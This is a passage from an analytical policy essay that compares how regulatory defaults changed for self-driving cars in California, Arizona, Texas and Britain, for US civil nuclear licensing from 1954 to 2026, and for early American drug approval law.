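In 2012, Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford, examined whether automated driving was legal under an international treaty, federal rules and all fifty state vehicle codes. He found no law that categorically banned it (Smith, 2013, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*). The main obstacle was the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it. Smith thought a car that drove as safely and lawfully as a reasonable person would probably meet this requirement. New York's rule that drivers keep one hand on the wheel was a smaller obstacle.

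The word "probably" mattered because, as Smith later said in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, a state that liked automated driving could conclude that its laws already allowed it, while a reluctant state could conclude the opposite.

Thierer's description of driverless cars as "captive" also has a basis. The federal standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a design with no steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, and a maker can normally sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. NHTSA has gradually loosened these restrictions. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a maker may certify a vehicle even if its design prevents the agency from running the standard tests. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) then adapted the crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls.

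A company that added sensors and software to an ordinary car was at first largely unrestricted by existing rules, while one that removed the steering wheel was restricted from the start. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, built its taxi service mostly on ordinary cars.

### California and Arizona choose differently

California passed a law on automated vehicles in 2012, and from September 2014 companies needed a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test them on public roads. Smith thought California, Nevada and Florida had mainly regulated something already lawful, although news reports said they had "legalized" the technology. If he was right, California switched from allowing the technology by default to requiring permission, and it did so before any company had a driverless car ready for the public.

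A similar bill failed in Arizona, which left companies free to test there without special registration. The state was therefore already permissive when Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order in August 2015 that directed state agencies to support self-driving cars. The order showed companies how the state would interpret its laws, which was valuable when legality depended so much on interpretation.

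In December 2016, Uber carried passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its cars didn't qualify because an employee was monitoring each one. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within a week. A permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. Uber instead trucked its cars to Arizona, where Governor Ducey welcomed them. It obtained a California permit the following March.

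On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and they listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

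California's permit might not have prevented the crash. Uber held one at the time, and the permit allowed the same kind of car on the road with one employee aboard. California did require companies to report crashes and times when a human had to take over, which might have exposed problems earlier, but officials did not test the software.

Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing by letter eight days after the death. Uber had already stopped its cars everywhere, so no court ruled on whether the letter was valid. Arizona did not adopt permits. An order Ducey issued 17 days before the crash already required companies to tell the state in writing that their cars met conditions such as stopping safely if the system failed, before running them with nobody at the wheel. The legislature put similar conditions into statute in 2021.

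California also went ahead as planned, and two weeks after Herzberg's death it began accepting applications to test and deploy cars with no human driver. Uber let its testing permit expire, and the DMV told the company that any new application would have to address the crash. The death was a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that drew attention to the issue, but neither state changed its default because of it.

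### Cruise loses its permits

In California, the DMV decides whether commercial robotaxis may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023, despite San Francisco's objections, the commission let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials only the video up to the car's first stop.

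Cruise halted its driverless service in every other state two days later, although no authority there had ordered it to. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The permit suspension contributed by closing Cruise's most important market while the company was spending heavily, but it wasn't the only cause.

Cruise had also left the dragging out of reports to NHTSA, which does not license robotaxis. The company paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in November 2024, admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Punishing Cruise for misleading the federal agency took more than a year, while California got the cars off the road in 22 days.

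### Texas switches to authorization

Texas wrote its permissive default into law in 2017. Companies could run driverless cars if the cars could obey traffic law, were insured and had a recording device. Cities could not add their own rules. When Cruise cars blocked streets near the University of Texas in September 2023, Austin officials could complain but had no power to restrict the company.

In 2025 the legislature reversed the default by requiring companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The department scheduled the requirement to take effect in May 2026. To get authorization, a company mostly has to declare that its vehicles meet conditions like those of the 2017 law and give the state a plan for dealing with emergency services. Officials can suspend the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

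This is a permit by the test in the first section, because a company stays off the road if the department does nothing. But it requires much less than California's permits do. Texas changed its default while tightening its requirements only modestly, which probably made the change easier for the industry to accept.

Texas is therefore a clear counterexample to strong lock-in. It has a business-friendly legislature, and by 2025 several well-funded companies were already operating there. Callander's theory suggests that such an industry could block new oversight. But legislators replaced the permissive default eight years after Texas wrote it into statute. They seem to have acted because commercial services were growing, not because a disaster forced them to.

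Before then, the difference between the two states affected how Tesla launched its robotaxis. In June 2025, Tesla began offering rides in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco area, where it had no driverless permit, the employee sat in the driver's seat.

### Congress leaves the states in charge

Two bills in 2017 would have created a national framework. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote, and a Senate committee approved the AV START Act, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bills would have let manufacturers sell many more vehicles that did not meet existing standards, and they would have preempted state rules on the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles.

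Frazier and Thierer (2026), in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, blame the bills' failure on safety advocates, unions, trial lawyers and insurers. They cite more than 278,000 motor vehicle deaths from 2018 to 2024 and argue that wider use of automated vehicles would have saved many lives, though they acknowledge that the bills' opponents can't be held responsible for all those deaths.

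Their argument is right that delay can cost lives, but it overstates how much the 2017 bills would have helped. In 2017, nobody had a driverless car that could safely serve a large city. The best safety evidence comes from Waymo's service, which has driven most of its miles since the start of 2024. Waymo also didn't need the bills' exemptions for its converted ordinary cars, and it could already operate in Arizona and Texas without a permit. Technical difficulty and cost probably held the industry back more than federal law did.

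The main federal change came from an agency instead of Congress. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order made federal rules stricter without requiring companies to get approval for anything. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a serious gap in the order: companies don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

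In 2025, NHTSA relaxed some reporting duties and opened an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States. That August, it granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, on public roads. The agency also announced plans to rewrite several standards for vehicles without manual controls. In the House, a new SELF DRIVE Act would raise the cap on exempt vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000 and require makers to prepare a documented argument that their system is safe. Frazier and Thierer reported in April 2026 that renewed efforts in the House faced the same opponents as before and that Congress had still not passed a law.

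### Britain requires authorization before wide use

Britain started with a permissive approach and later added a permit-based one. In 2015 the government advised that companies could test automated cars on any public road without a special permit if the vehicle was roadworthy and insured and a driver was ready to take over. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then set up an authorization system for vehicles that drive themselves. A minister may authorize a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

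The act also requires each authorised vehicle to have a company responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is not guilty of an offence if the car breaks the speed limit while driving itself. The government planned to introduce permits for smaller passenger services from 2026 and bring the full system into force in late 2027.

British legislators introduced the permit requirement before a driverless travel industry had developed. They avoided the later half of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology has become hard to control. They also reduced the earlier half, when its effects are hard to predict, by letting companies test first. But this approach delayed driverless services in Britain, while Waymo had been carrying the public in Phoenix without a human driver since 2020.

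### California takes Waymo off the freeways

California used its permit power again in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction covers both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

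Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo called the episodes largely isolated. But Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. After it resumed service later in the year, its cars again drove into a work zone. Waymo must now show the DMV that its cars can handle construction, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways without a human driver.

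The permit's main advantage here was precision. The DMV restricted one activity within six days and left Waymo free to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. Arizona's governor had acted against Uber in eight days, so speed doesn't distinguish permits from other arrangements. But a regulator that has already set conditions for a company can change one of them, and the company then has to prove it has fixed the problem.

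The order also affected other states. Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in its two California freeway markets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). As with Cruise, one state's permit decision changed what a company did across the country. Permissive states may therefore get some of the benefit of California's oversight without running a permit system.

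Waymo defends its record by calculating that, over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. These results are impressive, but the human benchmark excludes freeways. The figures also count only crashes, so they omit cars that drive into a closed work zone without hitting anything or get in an ambulance's way. The Verge (2026) noted a report that a Waymo had blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

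### Did permissive states get more deployment?

Arizona got driverless service before California. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Its mileage in California later caught up with its mileage in Arizona and then passed it. The totals below come from Waymo's current figures, its figures to December 2025 and the 2024 totals that The Verge (2024) reported.

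| Waymo's total driverless miles by | Phoenix | San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 15.4 million | 6.8 million | 14,000 |
| December 2025 | 68.6 million | 91.4 million | 10.7 million |
| June 2026 | 92.1 million | 149.5 million | 21.1 million |

California became Waymo's largest market despite its permit system. But the two Californian areas have about 17 million people and the Phoenix area about 5 million, so Phoenix still had roughly twice as many Waymo miles per resident by June 2026. Austin had almost no Waymo miles by June 2024, even though Texas had required no permit for seven years.

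Many other things could explain these differences. Phoenix has wide streets and little rain. San Francisco has dense demand for taxis and is close to the companies' engineers. Waymo's software had also improved each time it entered a new city. Permits may well have delayed the service in California, but no one can tell from the mileage figures by how much.

### Did they get more harm?

In the two most serious cases, Uber's car killed someone in a permissive state, and Cruise's car badly injured someone in California, which required permits. Two crashes are too few to compare legal systems, especially when Uber could have run the same tests in California.

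Crash rates provide far more data, but they don't separate the states either.

| City | State rules for most of the period | Waymo's injury crashes compared with human drivers (Waymo, to June 2026) | Waymo's police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers (IIHS, 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Permissive | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Austin | Permissive | 84% fewer | 4% more, from a small sample |
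| San Francisco | Permits | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | Permits | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |

San Francisco has the best result of the four cities in Waymo's analysis and one of the weaker ones in the independent IIHS study. The two studies used different periods and counted different crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that San Francisco's IIHS result might reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. Waymo's raw injury rates were somewhat lower in Phoenix and Austin than in the Californian cities. Human drivers in Phoenix also have fewer injury crashes per mile than those in San Francisco or Los Angeles, so the difference in Waymo's rates doesn't show that permissive rules made its cars safer.

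More fundamentally, Waymo's crash rates are weak evidence of what state permits do, because Waymo is one company using much the same technology in every city. If permits reduce harm, they probably do it by keeping out or stopping weaker companies, and those companies are missing from the comparison. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate because it didn't have Cruise's mileage.

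### The four questions

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the default change? | Yes, to permits in 2014 | No | Yes, under a 2025 law |
| Did stringency change? | Rose, as the state added conditions and reports; driverless cars became eligible for permits in 2018 | Rose slightly, through written declarations | Rose slightly, through authorization and the power to suspend it |
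| Did the authority change? | The DMV gained the main role, and the utilities commission oversees paid rides | State agencies stayed in charge | The state took over from cities in 2017, and its motor vehicle department gained the power to authorise in 2025 |
| What caused the change, and how long did it take? | Legislators acted in advance, two years after Google revealed its project | Companies were preparing to remove human drivers; under three years after the 2015 order | Commercial services grew; eight years after the 2017 law |

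The state rules provide little evidence of lock-in. All three states probably began with the same permissive default, and two of them replaced it, one before an industry existed and one after. Arizona kept its default after a fatal crash, but nothing indicates that its officials wanted to require permits and couldn't.

Federal self-certification has lasted much longer. The United States and Europe have regulated similar cars in opposite ways for decades, so the danger of the vehicles can't easily explain the difference. In 2016, the Transportation Department suggested that Congress consider giving it power to approve automated vehicles before sale. It warned that replacing self-certification would be a major change and need considerable resources. Congress never granted the power. An agency built to test cars after they go on sale would have to hire and train people to judge them beforehand,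 the kind of set-up cost that, in Pierson's theory, helps keep an old rule in place. America's greater reliance on lawsuits could also explain both the original choice and its survival.

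## Civil nuclear power: a licence requirement in force since 1954

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but no American company has ever been allowed to build a power reactor by certifying it itself. The first rule, set by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, kept private companies out of commercial nuclear work instead of licensing them. The Act created what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) calls a "virtual government monopoly", which the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran mainly to make weapons.

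Congress ended the monopoly eight years later. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the law for private companies by letting them build and run reactors if the AEC licensed them. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civil reactors first, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Companies had also told Congress that they could make little progress while the technical data stayed secret. The need for electricity was a minor motive.

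### A licence in two steps

Under the 1954 act, a company first applied for a construction permit. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed its safety analysis. The commissioners could then grant the permit without a finished design if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site without undue risk. Once the company had built the plant, the AEC reviewed it again before allowing it to load fuel. Officials knew it was risky to let construction start with safety questions open, but the technology was too new for general standards and they wanted reactors quickly.

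In an early case, a group of utilities applied in January 1956 to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee told the AEC privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners still approved the reactor by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional" to the permit, and refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report. The reactor, Fermi 1, partially melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

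### A regulator that promoted its industry

The 1954 act also required the AEC to encourage private nuclear power, so the agency that granted permits wanted companies to apply for them. The AEC's biggest obstacle was insurance. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million of damage per reactor, and a General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless the government provided additional coverage.

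The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to $60 million of private insurance and capped liability for one accident at the $560 million total. Nobody could estimate what a bad accident would cost, and Walker says that Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million "rather arbitrarily". Victims gained a guaranteed fund but could not collect more than the cap unless Congress approved more money. Walker regards the act as largely a way to promote the nuclear industry.

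It also made licensing stricter. Anderson was angry about the Detroit permit, so he attached provisions that gave the advisory committee a basis in statute, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them to get the insurance.

Congress intended the liability scheme to last ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another forty years. Reactor owners, however, now fund the layer of coverage above private insurance. As with the internet tax moratorium, a sunset clause did little to end a benefit the industry still wanted.

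### A boom under licence

In 1963, General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money on the plant, but the offer attracted other customers, as the company had hoped. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49% of the generating capacity they ordered. By the time Oyster Creek opened in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, although the industry's operating experience was with units of 200 megawatts or less.

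These orders are some evidence against Thierer's claim that technologies attract more investment when they start out without permit requirements. Subsidies and loss-making contracts also encouraged the orders, so they show only that licensing didn't prevent a rush to build, not that it was harmless.

The AEC couldn't keep up with its regulatory caseload, which grew by about 600% from 1965 to 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Its research was behind as well. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core. About 90% of the cooling water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, but the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and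 from Congress while it wrote interim standards.

### Stricter rules for the same licence

The next large change came from a general environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at licensing hearings only if somebody raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs reactors, then under construction in Maryland. In July 1971, a federal appeals court held that the AEC's reading "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, despite protests from utilities that feared long delays.

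After *Calvert Cliffs*, an applicant still needed the same licence, but the AEC had to weigh far more before granting it. Mahoney and Thelen would call this layering.

A rule can also look stricter on paper than it is in practice. In June 1971, the AEC proposed design targets that would cut the radioactive releases allowed from plants by a factor of about one hundred. But in 1968 most plants already released less than 3% of the liquid waste and less than 1% of the gas that the old limits allowed.

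By then, critics were saying that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate nuclear power because it also promoted it. President Nixon wanted a new agency because he hoped, after the oil embargo of 1973, that it would license plants faster. In 1974, Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

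On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. The NRC suspended new operating licences, then toughened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and required plans for evacuating people within ten miles.

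But the accident did not lead to a ban. The NRC resumed full-power licensing in August 1980 and licensed over forty more reactors in the next nine years. The accident also cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, because they placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before it happened.

The evacuation rule briefly gave states a new veto over nuclear plants, which the NRC hadn't expected. New York State refused to take part in emergency planning for Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate it. When Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, the NRC decided in 1988 that it could consider a utility's own plan instead, and it licensed the plant.

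### Combining the two steps

Shoreham's owner received its construction permit in 1973 and spent billions of dollars before learning that the plant would never open. In 1989, the NRC gave applicants the option of a combined licence, which covers construction and operation and settles most safety questions before building starts. Before the owner loads fuel, officials still check that the plant matches the licence. Congress wrote this approach into law in 1992.

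No company received a combined licence for a new plant until 2012, when the NRC approved two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and together cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion. The builders started before they finished the detailed design, and Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, went bankrupt in 2017. The combined licence may have worsened the delays and cost overruns, because many design changes during construction needed the NRC's approval.

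Some developers of newer designs have since returned to the two-step process, which lets them start building while still working out the details. The AEC used it in the 1950s for the same reason. The old procedure seems to survive partly because it suits unfamiliar technology, not only because it came first.

### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

Congress had asked for easier licensing before President Trump returned to office. A 2019 law required the NRC to write a framework suited to reactors that don't resemble existing water-cooled ones. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for some applicants and required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. That moved the agency slightly back towards the AEC's double role.

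On May 23, 2025, Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and to revise its rules wholesale. Martucci (2026), in *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*, counts several dozen rulemakings since then and gives the order's deadline as the end of 2026.

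| NRC rule | What it changes | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Offers a licensing framework for many kinds of reactor | In force |
| Government-tested designs | Lets applicants rely on earlier Energy or War Department authorizations | Final, October |
| Contested hearings | Aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in six months | Final, October |
| Advisory committee | Concentrates its reviews on novel or safety-significant issues | Direct final rule, November |
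| Microreactors | Would create a separate framework for very small or similarly low-risk reactors | Proposed |
| Environmental reviews | Would narrow them and exempt more projects | Proposed |
| Radiation protection | Would replace the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed |

The rules the NRC has finalised mostly affect procedure. An applicant whose design the Energy Department has already authorised must still show that the design meets the NRC's requirements and explain any differences in the design or site (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*). Hearings can now begin during the staff's technical review, but the licensing standards stay the same (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The advisory committee keeps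 an independent but narrower role (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Anderson strengthened safeguards including public hearings and the committee's reviews in 1957, so some of the first rules are loosening after almost seventy years.

The proposed radiation rule would go further. Plant owners must now keep exposure as far below the legal dose limits as they reasonably can, even if it is already low. Industry groups have long disliked this open-ended duty. The NRC wants clearer limits, which it says would still be well below any level known to affect health. Martucci calls the proposal particularly controversial.

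The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes nuclear power, thinks many of the proposals would improve licensing. But in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, it also asks for guardrails and for the NRC to publish its staff's advice and its commissioners' votes.

### Test reactors outside the NRC

A few new reactors do not need an NRC licence because the Department of Energy authorises them instead. Another of the May 2025 orders set a goal of at least three such test reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The department selected 11 projects in August 2025. The first to reach criticality was a small reactor that the company Antares built at Idaho National Laboratory, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026)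 counted four reactors that reached criticality before the deadline. Oklo's test reactor near Lockhart, Texas, had also done so by early August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

Antares went from selection to a chain reaction in under a year. That is fast, but it is a poor guide to how long a power station would take, because the test ran at "zero power", producing almost no heat and no electricity.

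These companies still needed a government agency's permission. The Energy Department and its predecessors have long authorised their own research reactors, and the pilot programme extends that power to projects that private companies hope to turn into products. The department both promotes these projects and judges their safety, two roles that Congress separated in 1974. A company that wants to sell power from a commercial version still needs a licence from the NRC.

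### What made American reactors expensive

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) reports that many energy analysts blame the slowdown in new plants on the AEC and NRC, and on the bureaucracy and litigation that grew around them. If the analysts are right, the licence requirement did enormous damage. The cost studies partly support this view, but less than its proponents suggest.

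Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They used the "overnight" cost, which is what a reactor would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. The cheapest American reactors of the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while some that were unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost around $11,000. Costs rose much more slowly in France and fell in South Korea.

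Overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, nearly tripled among American reactors that builders started between 1967 and 1972 and completed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, rising by about 23% a year. Rules introduced after the accident can't have caused that increase, although the stricter rules of the early 1970s might have contributed.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the study had chosen its data selectively and that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends. They also objected to leaving out interest. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over the construction period and borrows at 8%, interest adds about 17% to the overnight cost of a five-year project, but about 58% to that of a twelve-year project. A study of overnight costs therefore misses much of the harm from delay, whether the regulator or the builder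 causes it.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues broke the cost of American nuclear plants into components and traced why each had changed. Soft factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, which they attribute only partly to safety regulations. In recent projects, workers' productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Later plants of the same design cost more than the first ones, although costs usually fall as companies gain experience.

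These results don't rule out regulation as a cause. Some supervisors were probably there to produce records that the NRC wanted, and a rule that changes halfway through construction can leave hundreds of workers idle. But unfinished designs and poor management can also leave workers idle, as they did at Vogtle. Neither study can measure the cost of requiring a licence at all, because there are no unlicensed commercial reactors to compare with licensed ones.

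### South Korea, Germany and Austria

South Korea also requires a construction permit and an operating licence. Its state-owned utility built similar reactors one after another, using many of the same suppliers, and costs fell as it did so, according to data collected by Lovering and her colleagues. Critics point out that the Korean figures come from the industry. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from weak oversight. Even so, South Korea shows that a country can keep a permit system and still build reactors quickly.

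Germany went from licensing nuclear power to banning it. A 1959 law required licences, and a 2002 amendment prohibited new power reactors and limited how long existing ones could run. Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010, then reversed the extension within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

Austria's ban came from almost the kind of experiment that Freitas-Groff studied. In November 1978, the country held a referendum on whether to start a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear power stations, and the ban still stands 48 years later. A slightly different turnout could have opened the plant. But the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 turned many Europeans against nuclear power, and Austria might then have closed the reactor, as Italy closed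 its own.

### The four questions

In 1954, the United States went from prohibiting private power reactors to requiring permission for them, and that default has held for 72 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator in January 1975, and the Energy Department has recently taken over authorization for a small group of test reactors.

The rules became much stricter from about 1970 and have started to loosen since 2019. Environmental law and a court ruling tightened them within two years, and the Three Mile Island accident tightened them again within months. The loosening has been slower. Orders for plants under the earlier licensing process dried up in 1978, and the first combined licence was issued more than three decades later, in 2012. The present rewrite of the rules is driven more by demand for electricity and a sympathetic president than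 by any new discovery about safety.

The licence requirement has lasted, but it is poor evidence of lock-in. Every country with commercial reactors controls them closely, and none began by letting anyone build one without permission, so there is no permissive case to compare. A reactor can contaminate a region, and the industry handles material that has military uses. These dangers have been present throughout and would probably have led to a licence requirement sooner or later. The only stricter American starting rule, the government monopoly, ended after just eight years, once companies and officials both wanted it gone.

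The default of requiring a licence explains very little of what happened to the industry, so the stringency of the rules has to be judged separately. American utilities needed a licence both in 1967, when they ordered 31 reactors, and in the decades after 1978, when they ordered almost none.

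## Checking the pattern against medicines, medical software and gene splicing

The internet, drones, autonomous vehicles and nuclear power are a weak sample because their legal histories are well known. People mostly write about a technology's regulation if somebody fought over it. Spreadsheets and bar codes also started without permits and still need none, but few people have written about that because so little happened.

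Suppose that the default has changed for 20 technologies out of 100, and that historians write about 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Readers will then find 16 histories of change and 16 of continuity, so change will seem to happen half the time, although the true rate is one in five. The bias could also favor continuity if historians prefer cases like nuclear power, where a single rule seems to have lasted throughout.

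The four histories are also mostly American, and the United States has unusually many bodies that can block a law. Hindsight is another problem, because an accident shortly before a law looks like its cause, while people forget accidents that changed nothing. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a forum post, argues that notable disasters "heavily predict regulation" and gives examples from nuclear power and medicine. But stricter rules followed in those cases, and a proper test would also count disasters that led to no new rules.

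Medicines, medical software and gene splicing aren't a random sample either, since all three are biomedical and their histories are again mostly American. They can still show whether a pattern in the first four cases holds anywhere else.

### Medicines

On June 30, 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt signed two laws with opposite defaults. Under the Meat Inspection Act, packers could not sell meat across state lines until a federal inspector had approved it. The Pure Food and Drug Act banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but let companies sell new ones without testing them. The large meatpackers at first opposed inspection. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged public trust in their products, they accepted it on condition that taxpayers paid the inspectors.

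Meat still needs inspection before sale, but the permissive default for medicines ended. By 1937, a bill to replace the drug law had been stuck in Congress for about five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of its official history. That autumn, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Massengill's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children.

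*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that selling an untested medicine was legal. The FDA could seize Massengill's only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

Congress passed the new law in June 1938. The deaths revived the stalled bill and led legislators to add a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The case fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, since a suitable bill was already waiting when the disaster happened.

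The default may not have changed in 1938. Under the new system, a company's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. *Part II* describes this as approval before sale, but it was notification if the test is what happens when the agency does nothing. Drugs did not need the FDA's explicit approval until Congress amended the law in 1962. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study of how agencies keep up with new technology, also dates the FDA's power to approve drugs to 1962. The permissive default therefore lasted either 32 or 56 years after the first general federal drug law.

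A determined reviewer could delay a drug's approval well past the 60-day deadline. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold abroad. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, thought the safety evidence was too thin. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. By late 1961, foreign officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It affected thousands of children worldwide, but the FDA identified only 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without approval.

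The thalidomide disaster helped to pass a bill that began with a different purpose. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959. Congress dropped his price controls but kept much of the rest, and the 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide's main problem was safety, so the disaster alone does not explain the new efficacy requirement.

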